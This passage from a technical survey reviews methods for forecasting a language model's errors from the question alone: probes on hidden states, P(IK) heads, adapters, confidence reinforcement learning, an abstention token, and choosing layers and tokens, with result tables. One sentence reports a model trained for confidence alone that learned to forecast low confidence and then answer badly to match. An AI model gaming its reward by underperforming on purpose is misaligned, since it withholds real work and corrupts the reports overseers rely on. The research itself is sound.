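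The probe has a trainable vector q, called the query. For each token j, it multiplies q by the token's hidden state hⱼ and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ).

It then takes the weighted average of the hidden states and passes it to a logistic regression:

ĥ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ,

p̂ = σ(v · ĥ + b).

Here v is a second trainable vector, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a probability of error. If the hidden states have 2,560 numbers, the whole probe has 5,121 weights. Training adjusts them together to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

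−[y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)],

where y is the label. The formula works equally well with a label of 0 or 1 and with a soft label such as 0.3.

With three tokens whose products with q are 0, 0 and 2, the weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. A plain average would give each token a third. The difference matters more in a long prompt. If only one token in 200 carries useful information, a plain average gives it a weight of 0.005. Attention pooling gives the same token half the total weight if its product with q is 5.3 and the other products are 0.

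Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each combination of five models and three datasets, using 8,456 questions from SQuAD and 6,000 each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Every prompt included a source text. Their baseline was a linear probe on the plain average of all the prompt tokens. The table gives the AUROC of the baseline and then of attention pooling, both with greedy labels.

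| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.565 → 0.654 | 0.586 → 0.628 | 0.569 → 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.586 → 0.770 | 0.634 → 0.690 | 0.566 → 0.581 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.703 → 0.852 | 0.639 → 0.790 | 0.588 → 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.640 → 0.739 | 0.615 → 0.729 | 0.596 → 0.601 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.654 → 0.732 | 0.594 → 0.702 | 0.566 → 0.633 |

Attention pooling gains 8.6 points on average and does worse in one case out of fifteen. Miftakhova and Zaytsev give the largest gain as 23.1 points, but the largest in these results is 18.3, or 21.5 if the attention probe also uses soft labels. The closest match to 23.1 is a gain of 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They also write that the advantage disappears on questions of this type, but they report gains of 14 points or more on BoolQ for three of the four models.

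### The missing comparison with the last token

These gains are over a weak baseline. According to the paper's experiment description and appendix, the linear probe averages every prompt token, including the source text, at the last layer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that intermediate layers were often more informative. They didn't test a linear probe on the last prompt token, which is the standard choice elsewhere. Their results therefore show that learned weights beat equal weights, but not that a probe needs more than one token.

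They credit the baseline to Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FactCheckmate*, but the original design is stronger. It uses a small two-layer network instead of a linear probe, and its input can be the average of the question's tokens, their maximum or the last token alone. Alnuhait and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on validation questions. After training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their classifier was generally right 70% to 79% of the time on a version of Natural Questions without source texts. On science exam questions, it was right more than 90% of the time for most models. Grading by exact match probably contributed to that result, since a question whose reference answer is a long phrase will almost always count as a failure.

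Zeng and colleagues made the missing comparison in their experiments on images. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, they trained the same classifier on different tokens and layers. The last token gave an AUROC of 0.820 at the best layer and 0.801 at the final layer. The average of all tokens at the final layer gave 0.691. Switching from that average to the last token raised the AUROC by 11 points at the same layer, and by 13 points when the best layer was also used. Both gains are larger than attention pooling's average gain over a similar baseline.

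Zeng and colleagues also compared attention pooling with a last-token probe across five benchmarks and three models. Attention pooling scored higher in 12 of the 15 cases, but its average gain over all 15 was only 2.5 points. When they replaced the photographs in A-OKVQA with written captions, the gain shrank from 2.12 points to 0.06.

Attention pooling may have learned to rely on the last token in Miftakhova and Zaytsev's experiments. In a chat model, that token is usually the same piece of the template in every prompt, so its hidden state should be easy for the query vector to pick out. But image questions and captions differ from paragraphs of source text, and attention pooling's advantage over a last-token probe could be larger for them. Testing a last-token probe on the same three datasets would show whether it is.

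### Matching the design to the labels and the prompt

With a few hundred labels, the difference of averages is the safest choice. It has no training process that can go wrong, and it is the only one of these designs with published results from so few examples.

Attention pooling can fail even with a suitable dataset. On MMLU-Pro, Miftakhova and Zaytsev's attention probe for Qwen2.5-3B learned nothing from greedy labels, while the linear probe on the plain average reached 0.639. If every entry of q is zero, attention pooling gives all the tokens equal weight and becomes identical to that linear probe, so training failed to find a better solution that was available. Zeng and colleagues start with q close to zero so that training begins near the plain average. They also divide the products by the square root of the hidden state's length to keep the weights from concentrating on one token too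 early.

With several thousand labels and short text prompts, a linear probe on the last token, fitted by logistic regression, is a reasonable default. The caption experiment suggests that attention pooling would add almost nothing. Attention pooling also requires saving activations for all the tokens in each question. For 6,000 questions of 200 tokens each, with 2,560 two-byte numbers per token, that takes about 6 gigabytes, compared with 31 megabytes for the last token alone.

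Attention pooling makes more sense when the prompt contains a document or an image, because the useful information may be spread over many tokens. But length alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. The average gain was 4.4 points on HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts from a longer text, compared with 12.0 on SQuAD. For anyone with enough labels to train an attention probe, training a last-token probe on the same questions takes almost no extra work and is a good way to check whether the more complicated design predicts better.

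The gated network is the hardest to justify. It would be easiest to justify with a very large set of labels covering many kinds of task, where a feature can mean different things in different contexts. But with labels like these, the network can also do well by recognizing the source of a question, so it would need to be tested on datasets kept entirely out of training.

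## Training the model to estimate whether it knows the answer

Probes leave the language model unchanged. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained the model itself, together with an extra output, to estimate P(IK), its probability of answering a question correctly. Much of the later work on question-only prediction builds on this approach.

### How P(IK) training works

The extra output, called a value head, turns a token's hidden state into a probability. It can do this at any token, but Kadavath and colleagues trained and tested it only at the last token of the prompt.

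If 20 of the 30 answers sampled for a question were correct, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". These copies have the same effect as a soft label of ⅔. Training used an unusually large batch size of 7,680 because the individual labels are noisy.

Kadavath and colleagues also considered asking the model to write its confidence as a percentage. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would then be enough for it to do this on a new kind of task, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the head instead.

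### What changes when the whole model learns

Both a probe and a trained head compute

p = g(h(x)),

where h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x and g is the classifier that reads it. Fitting a probe adjusts only g. P(IK) training adjusts g and h together, and in the largest model h depends on 52 billion parameters.

A high AUROC after fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to predict its errors, but not that it could already do so before training. Fine-tuning could create a useful feature that the model's hidden states lacked, for example by teaching the model that it usually fails on questions about minor sports. A probe can't add such a feature, so if the hidden states contained nothing related to the model's chance of success, the probe's AUROC would be 0.5 however long it was trained. The fine-tuned model might also have learned which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and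 colleagues raise this second possibility and tested it by exchanging training labels between two models, with mixed results.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights that produce the answers. The labels are based on the model's answers before fine-tuning, and the training loss doesn't keep those answers from changing. A system that used P(IK) would probably need to keep the original model to write the answers.

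### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA plus arithmetic, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and writing Python functions.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
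| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |

The trivia-trained head was better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions, but this may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. The arithmetic set runs from "What is 4 plus 9?" to multiplying three-digit numbers, so the length of the numbers indicates much of the difficulty. Python functions and LAMBADA passages have no such obvious cue, and the head was much worse at ranking them. Transfer improved with size across the four models tested, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

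The trivia-trained head was well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks. On LAMBADA, the worst case, it gave nearly every passage a low score, although the model could often supply the missing word. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5.

Training on all four tasks fixed this on those tasks without making the head worse on trivia. The head was still unreliable on mathematical word problems, which neither version had trained on. It had been underconfident on them, and the wider training made it overconfident.

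### Adding an article or a hint

P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the score rose to 78%. They had trained the head only on questions without articles.

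They repeated the test on TriviaQA, which supplies relevant Wikipedia articles with its questions. Adding the article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text. P(IK) is therefore closer to an estimate of whether the model can answer the prompt than of whether it remembers the fact. The score can be low for a question alone and high for the same question with a document without contradiction, because the document improves the model's chance of answering correctly.

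The head doesn't reliably distinguish correct added text from incorrect text, though. Wrong hints made its estimates for mathematical word problems somewhat too high, even though a model that follows a wrong hint is less likely to succeed. A misleading document could presumably have the same effect on its estimate for a trivia question.

The trivia-trained head's response to context also seems to depend on the form of the task. LAMBADA passages usually contain what the model needs to work out the missing word, yet the head gave these prompts low scores. It may have learned to recognize helpful text only when a trivia question follows it.

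### Adapters and cheaper labels

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, developed a close descendant of P(IK) called EliCal. A linear head reads the last question token at the final layer, as a simple probe would. The original weights stay frozen, but each weight matrix W receives a small trainable correction, or adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r)AB.

A and B are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, r is the dimension they share, and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 8, as in these experiments, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

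Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly, so its answers need not change. But the adapter alters the hidden states of the whole prompt, so a system would have to process the prompt once with the adapter on to get the score and again with it off to get the answer. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues avoid the second pass by using a special token and applying their extra weights only at that token.

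EliCal trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the share of 20 sampled answers that agree in meaning with its greedy answer, which requires no reference answers. In the second, it learns to predict the share of sampled answers that are correct, and 1,000 questions with reference answers are enough. Ni and colleagues used about 560,000 training questions from five datasets. They tested on new questions from those datasets and on five other datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

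| Training | 7B, same datasets | 7B, new datasets | 32B, same datasets | 32B, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.729 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.796 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 correctness labels | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| All correctness labels | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.860 |

Adding agreement labels reduces the number of correctness labels needed. The 7B model trained in two stages, using both kinds of label, came within 0.02 of the version trained on every correctness label. It was also better calibrated than the version trained on 1,000 correctness labels alone, with an expected calibration error of 0.05 instead of 0.15 on the familiar datasets.

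The average AUROC is no lower on new datasets partly because each dataset is weighted by its number of questions. PopQA, a set of questions generated from simple facts, supplies 43% of the questions in the new datasets. The 7B model's AUROC was 0.917 on PopQA and about 0.78 to 0.80 on the other four. If every dataset counted equally, the average would be 0.841 on the familiar datasets and 0.817 on the new ones. This loss is still small, but most questions in both groups come from Wikipedia.

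Agreement fails as a training target when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the 7B model's AUROC after agreement training was only 0.544. The 1,000 correctness labels, about 300 of which would have come from this dataset, raised it to 0.821. The head probably learned which types of question the model tends to get wrong, since so few examples can't have taught it much about individual facts.

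The final AUROC was 0.844 whether each agreement label was based on two samples or 20. Sampling noise matters little when averaged over half a million questions, which fits the theoretical argument for spending a labelling budget on more questions rather than more samples per question.

Ni and colleagues also trained the linear head alone on a frozen model, which makes it an ordinary probe, and it did worse than the version with adapters. This is fairly direct evidence that changing the hidden states helps, although a probe on a middle layer might have narrowed the gap.

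A separate model can also make the prediction. *KBM* (2024) describes a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B that judges whether a question is known or unknown before Qwen2-7B Instruct answers it. The training labels come from sampled answers, with a cut-off of 0.9 for counting a question as known. This strict cut-off suits a system that can look up anything the model doesn't answer consistently well.

### Stating a confidence before the answer

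Kadavath and colleagues thought that written percentages deserved another try. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, returned to them with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. In their method, CoCA, the model writes a number between 0 and 1 and then its answer. For each training problem it produces a group of such outputs. The reward for a stated confidence s is

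−(s − p̂)²,

where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group. If six of ten answers are correct, a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.09, while 0.6 earns the maximum of 0. The answer earns a separate reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training applies each reward only to the tokens responsible for it. Because p̂ comes from the current model, the target also keeps up as the model improves.

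Training the answer and the confidence together proved important. When Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then for confidence alone, it learned to state low confidence and make that forecast accurate by answering badly. On one simple vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and then wrote, "I need more context and information to provide a proper answer." P(IK) training doesn't reward this behaviour, because its labels come from answers sampled beforehand.

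Li and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on factual questions. The table gives the AUROC on those questions for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Stated confidence, no confidence training | Text-only predictor | Probe | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 7B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

CoCA transferred best at every size, though its lead shrank to 0.05 for the largest model. The comparison isn't exact, because training changed the answers, so each method predicted the errors of a somewhat different model. On mathematics itself, the probe beat CoCA for the 7B model, 0.84 to 0.71. The simple probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained directly on trivia reached 0.758 on TriviaQA with the same 7B model. Training on the same kind of question as the test may therefore matter more than the method.

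CoCA also lowered factual accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points compared with models trained for accuracy alone, and the smallest model lost 10 points on code. The loss can be larger with other designs. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods that train confidence and answers in the same weights. Their accuracy on mathematics was 9.9 and 5.0 points lower than with a confidence predictor that had its own weights.

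### A token for "I don't know"

*I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) adds a token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary. The model can give this token a high probability where it would otherwise begin an answer, so a system can use that probability to estimate the model's uncertainty before sampling any tokens.

Training continues on ordinary web text and requires no questions or grades. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to the new one. The share that moves is

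λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct) / p(top)).

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ is 0.3, so the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for the new token. The factor of ½ keeps the new token's target from exceeding the correct token's. When the model's top prediction is correct, an extra penalty discourages it from using the new token.

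Mistral 7B was trained on a billion tokens in this way. Before training, it answered every TriviaQA question, rephrased as a sentence to complete, and got 52.0% right. After training, it answered about 72% of the questions and got 72.5% of those right, so the total number of correct answers didn't fall. On PopQA, the trained model answered only about 26% of the questions. It got 78.1% of those right, but its correct answers fell from 35.5% of all questions to 20.5%.

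Much of this is possible without the new token. Cohen and colleagues also had the original model abstain whenever its first answer token had a low probability. At nearly the same number of correct answers on PopQA, 64.6% of the original model's attempted answers were right, compared with 78.1% for the model trained with the new token. That improvement requires retraining the whole model. The training also failed in the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. They initially gave the new token a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the training updates far too large.

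*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a later method with a similar name, but it places its "I don't know" token after the answer, so it does not forecast whether the model will answer correctly.

### Scores that need no training

The simplest way to estimate whether an unchanged model will succeed is to ask it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

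More recent models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the models' estimates fell, but by less than their success rates.

A yes-or-no question gives a finer score than a written percentage. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question accurately. They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, without generating either:

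P(YES) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z is the raw score that the model gives each word. The same calculation works on hidden states from earlier layers and tokens. Their full method, Internal Confidence, averages the results, with weights that shrink rapidly with distance from the last layer and last token. With the setting they used, the formula gives about 72% of the layer weight to the last layer and 27% to the one before it.

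The table compares the AUROC of plain P(YES) with that of Internal Confidence on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.649 → 0.647 | 0.613 → 0.607 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.554 → 0.687 | 0.584 → 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.678 → 0.719 | 0.600 → 0.626 |

Averaging helped the two larger models on trivia and made little difference elsewhere. Internal Confidence was not consistently better calibrated in Chen and colleagues' results, although they write that it was. For the 14B model on TriviaQA, its expected calibration error was 26.5%, compared with 3.5% for an equal-weight average over layers and tokens.

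For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the difference-of-averages probe reached 0.804, compared with 0.687 here. The gap is only approximate because the two experiments used different prompts and graders. The probe worked well with only 160 labelled questions, so training-free scores are most useful when there are no labels or when the questions change too often to label.

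## Choosing the layer and the token to read

A probe that works well at one layer can fail at another. In published results, probes consistently perform poorly at the earliest layers, but the best later layer differs between studies.

### Where the studies find the best layer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested every second layer of their smaller models and every fourth layer of the larger ones. On trivia, the AUROC was low in the early layers, then rose and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was between 44% and 79% of the way through the network for five of the six models, and 95% of the way through for Llama 3.3 70B.

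Ji and colleagues found that forecasts from Llama-2-7B improved with layer depth, up to the deepest layers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared the first layer, the last layer, and the layers one quarter, halfway and three quarters of the way between them. Middle layers were consistently among the best, but the single best layer depended on the model and the dataset.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA). The best depth to read before the answer differed clearly between the three.

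| Study | What the probe reads | Probe | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Last prompt token | Difference of averages | 44% to 95%, by model |
| Ji and colleagues | Last query token | Gated network | Deepest layers |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | All prompt tokens | Attention pooling | Often the middle |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | State just before the answer | Linear | 58% (trivia), 69% (GSM8K), 83% (MedQA) |

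Part of the disagreement is probably noise. Once the AUROC levels off, several layers are nearly tied, and which one scores highest is a matter of chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 had the highest AUROC on the questions set aside for choosing a layer, but layer 16 was ahead on the remaining trivia questions, by 0.803 to 0.802.

The best layer also depends on the kind of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested directions learned from trivia on other datasets, using either the best layer for trivia or the best layer for the new dataset. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC on simple arithmetic was 0.835 at layer 76, the best layer for trivia, and 0.979 at layer 32, the best for arithmetic. On average over the six models, using the trivia layer lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 on questions about cities and Olympic medals, 0.06 on GSM8K and 0.08 on simple arithmetic. The true losses are probably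 a little smaller, because each new dataset's best layer seems to have been chosen using the scores on that dataset.

Ji and colleagues may have found the deepest layers best because of how they graded answers. Their labels depended partly on ROUGE-L, which rewards particular wording, and the deepest layers are where a model selects its next word. A probe there might detect the likely form of the answer as well as its correctness. The choice of token could also matter, because a probe on the last token can use a fact about a name only after the model has passed it to that token. Attention pooling can read the fact at the name itself, perhaps several layers earlier. Ji and colleagues also used a far larger classifier than the other studies. No one has changed these factors one at a time on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

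There is no dependable rule for guessing the layer in a new model either. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting back from the end. Their median best layers were 9, 11 and 11 layers before the last in models with 28, 36 and 64 layers. These counts vary less than the same layers' depths as percentages (68%, 69% and 83%). But each median covers only three datasets, and in the models Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied, the best trivia layers ranged from 3 to 19 layers before the last. Miftakhova and Zaytsev suspect that the best layer moves deeper as models grow. Llama 3.3 70B fits that idea, but the best layer was at 69% of the depth in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and at 79% in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

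### How choosing a layer can inflate the score

The best layer is hard to guess, so most researchers try several and keep the one that scores highest. This inflates the reported score if they use the same questions to choose the layer and to evaluate it.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe at any of them has a true AUROC of 0.75. On a test set with 300 right and 300 wrong answers, each measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors were independent across layers, the highest of the 32 measured values would be 0.79 on average. Reporting that value would overstate the probe's AUROC by about 0.04.

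The errors aren't independent, because every layer processes the same questions and neighbouring layers hold similar states. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be about 0.013. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the effect for probes that read information about characters, not correctness. The best of 12 layers beat a properly selected layer by 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. These differences are small, but so are many improvements reported in this field, including the average gain from soft labels.

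The remedy is to divide the labelled questions into three sets:

1. Fit a probe at each candidate layer on the training questions.
2. Compare the layers on separate validation questions and keep the best one.
3. Score that layer once, on test questions that played no part in the choice.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reserved trivia questions for choosing the layer, and Mrykhin and Malykh chose the layer for their linear probe on 1,000 validation questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared depths on the validation and test questions to save time and computation. Their curves are still useful for seeing the general pattern, but the score at the best depth is probably somewhat too high.

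When there are few labels, rotating which part of the data is used for testing wastes less of it. *Character Information in Language Models* divides the data into three parts, and for each test part it chooses the layer that did best on the other two. The final score is the average over the three test parts, each of which may use a different layer.

Trying several tokens makes the problem worse. With five tokens at the end of a chat template and 32 layers, there are 160 candidates, so chance will inflate the best score even more. Choosing the token and layer together on the validation questions solves this too.

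Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, propose a way to choose the layer without labels. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer, roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe them. This dimension usually peaks once in the middle layers and again near the output. They pick the layer at the first peak, after discarding early bumps where the dimension soon climbs higher. They hypothesize that the first peak reflects meaning and the later one the surface details of the next word. The rule found near-optimal layers in their experiments, but they used hidden states from finished answers, so it would need testing on the last prompt token.

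### Averaging all the layers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. At the last prompt token, they fit a separate logistic regression at each layer. Its input is the output of one attention head, a part of the layer's attention block, chosen for its AUROC on the training questions. Each regression produces a score on the log-odds scale, where 0 means even chances. The final score is the plain average over layers:

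L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ)/m,

where m is the number of layers.

Averaging helps because each layer's score combines a signal with noise, and some of the noise differs between layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and at each one the average scores for right and wrong answers are 1 standard deviation apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC of a single layer is

Φ(1/√2) = 0.76,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now suppose that the scores from any two layers have a correlation of 0.6 within each group. Averaging doesn't change the gap between the groups, but it lowers the variance from 1 to

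(1 + 31 × 0.6)/32 = 0.61.

The standard deviation falls to 0.78, so the groups are now 1/0.78 = 1.28 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC rises to 0.82.

The correlation limits the gain because noise that all the layers share doesn't average out. Eight layers give 0.81, and even an infinite number would give only 0.82. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments with three models. The AUROC rose as they went from two evenly spaced layers to eight, and changed little after that. Averaging over the whole network also worked better than averaging over either half.

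### Why fitted weights add so little

In the example, every layer is equally good, so equal weights are the best possible. Real layers differ, and it seems natural to give better ones more weight. The best linear weights, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, are

w = Σ⁻¹d.

Here d lists the gap between the two groups at each layer, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the layers' scores within the groups. Σ has 528 different numbers to estimate from the training questions for a model with 32 layers, and 2,080 for one with 64.

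Guo and colleagues compared three ways of using the same probes on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Benchmark | Best single layer | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| HELM | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.885 |

Equal weights beat the single layer in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Fitted weights beat equal weights by at most 0.56 points and trailed them by at most 0.72.

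To explain this, Guo and colleagues split each set of layer scores into its average and the differences between layers. They then prove that

R² = χ² + (1 − t)²/(1 − θ),

where R is the separation with the best possible weights, divided by the separation with equal weights. The other symbols describe the differences between layers:

- χ is the separation that the differences could provide without the average, relative to the average's own separation.
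- θ is the share of the average's variance within the groups that the differences can predict.
- t is the share of the average's gap between the groups that the differences can predict.

So χ² is the contribution of the differences, and the remaining term is the contribution of whatever they can't predict about the average.

For Llama-2-7B on HaluEval2, χ is 0.696, t is 0.458 and θ is 0.479. This gives R² = 0.484 + 0.564 = 1.048, so R is 1.024. The differences between layers give 70% as much separation as the average, but most of their information is already in the average. If t were 0 and the other two values stayed the same, R would be 1.55. With R at 1.024, even perfect weights would improve the separation by only 2.4%, or about 0.6 points of AUROC. In the experiment, errors in estimating the weights outweighed this gain, and the fitted weights reached 0.804 on new questions, against 0.809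 for equal weights. Across all 18 combinations, the estimated R was between 1.02 and 1.12.

Fitted weights do much worse when labels are scarce. When fitted on one sixteenth of their training data, they scored 0.2 to 9.2 points below equal weights in every combination. Pulling the estimate of Σ towards a simpler form prevented most of this loss, but never beat equal weights by more than 0.79 points, even when Guo and colleagues chose the strength of the correction on the test questions.

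The experiment may be somewhat unfair to both alternatives, though, because Guo and colleagues chose the single layer and fitted the weights using scores on the same questions that had trained the probes. A probe usually does better on its training questions than on new ones, and this gap can vary between layers. Using validation questions instead might have led to a better layer and better weights. The choice of layer was also unstable, changing between the five training sets in 14 of the 18 combinations.

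### Results for the model's own answers

In HaluEval2, TrueFalse and HELM, each prompt contains a finished statement, such as "Hungerford is a town in Ireland", and the label marks whether it is true. The probe reads the last token before any answer, but the claim it classifies is already in the prompt, so these datasets don't test forecasts. Having the claim in the prompt probably helps to explain the very high scores on TrueFalse. The comparison between single layers, fitted weights and equal weights also comes entirely from classifying such statements.

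Only the fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a probe can predict errors in the model's own answers. Its questions target common misconceptions. Each model answered at temperature 0, and GPT-5.4 marked a response as wrong if it contained any factual error. For each model, the table compares HalluTracer with SIVR-PD, which learns how to combine layers, and with the best of three other probes.

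| Model | HalluTracer | SIVR-PD | Best of three other probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.797 | 0.790 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.734 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.711 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.661 |

HalluTracer has the highest AUROC for five of the six models, but its average lead over SIVR-PD is only 1.4 points. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 4.4 points across the five test sets, so the lead for any one model means little. The results are consistent with equal weights doing about as well as learned ones. They are weaker evidence that many layers work better than one, because the methods in the table differ in other ways, and Guo and colleagues don't report a single-layer version of HalluTracer on TruthfulQA.

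Averaging is still an attractive default because it doesn't need a validation set to choose the layer. A simpler version would probably work as well. When Guo and colleagues replaced the attention heads with ordinary hidden states, the AUROC changed by at most 0.5 points on two of the statement benchmarks and rose by about 2 points on HELM. Using eight evenly spaced layers should capture most of the benefit and take less storage.

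Miftakhova and Zaytsev point out that a system can read a single middle layer before the model has finished processing the prompt. If the system declines the question at that point, it avoids computing the remaining layers, an advantage lost when averaging across layers. The saving is small compared with the computation needed to write a long answer, but it could matter for long documents.

### Which token to read

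The last prompt token is the usual choice because it is the only one whose state can reflect the entire prompt. An average over all the tokens includes many states that reflect only part of the question. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging did worse for this reason, and averaging also did worse in Zeng and colleagues' image experiments.

The last token can carry information from a difficult word earlier in the question. Ji and colleagues measured how strongly each word of the prompt influenced the forecast. In "How many years ago did early amniotes diverge into two groups?", which Llama-2-7B answered wrongly, the unfamiliar word "amniotes" had a large influence. In a Chinese sentence to be translated, the word for "sparrow" had a large influence, and the model had mistaken that word for a person called Maggie. These examples are only illustrations.

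A third option is the last token of a name, such as "Hungerford". This suits a predictor of how well the model answers questions about the town overall, as in KEEN, a probe on entity names that Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe. It is less suitable for predicting the answer to a particular question. If the prompt begins "Hungerford is a town. In what year…", the state at the name is the same whatever question follows, so it can't be used to distinguish an easy question about the town from a hard one. The system also has to find the name first, and some questions contain several names or none.

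Mrykhin and Malykh read the same token but change the model's hidden state there. They insert a few trainable vectors into the prompt, usually at the beginning, so that every later token can attend to them. They train these vectors together with a linear probe and keep the model itself frozen. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, the resulting forecasts, made before the answer, beat those of an ordinary linear probe that was given the answer. But training is slow, taking about 85 minutes on a GPU for Qwen3 8B on trivia and about 27 hours for Qwen3 32B on GSM8K. As with EliCal's adapter, getting the model's normal answer also requires a second pass over the prompt.

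### The first tokens of the answer

Waiting for one or two answer tokens may not improve a forecast, even though they show which answer the model has started to give, because the model's uncertainty can largely disappear after the first token of an error. Suppose the model begins to place Hungerford in Ireland, and "Ireland" takes two tokens, "Ire" and "land". The model may be quite unsure about "Ire", but once it has written that, "land" is almost certain, although the answer is still wrong.

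*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests this idea on responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages, using signals computed from the model's scores for each possible next token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) summarizes research as finding that the first token of a hallucinated passage has the strongest uncertainty signal and that models tend to commit to an answer at the first step of generation.

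Short answers favour an early forecast, because a score computed before generation can already use the probabilities for the first answer token. In a longer reply that begins "The town of Hungerford is in", the first token reveals little, and the informative token comes several words later. These findings concern token probabilities, though, and don't show how the AUROC of a hidden-state probe changes from one answer token to the next.

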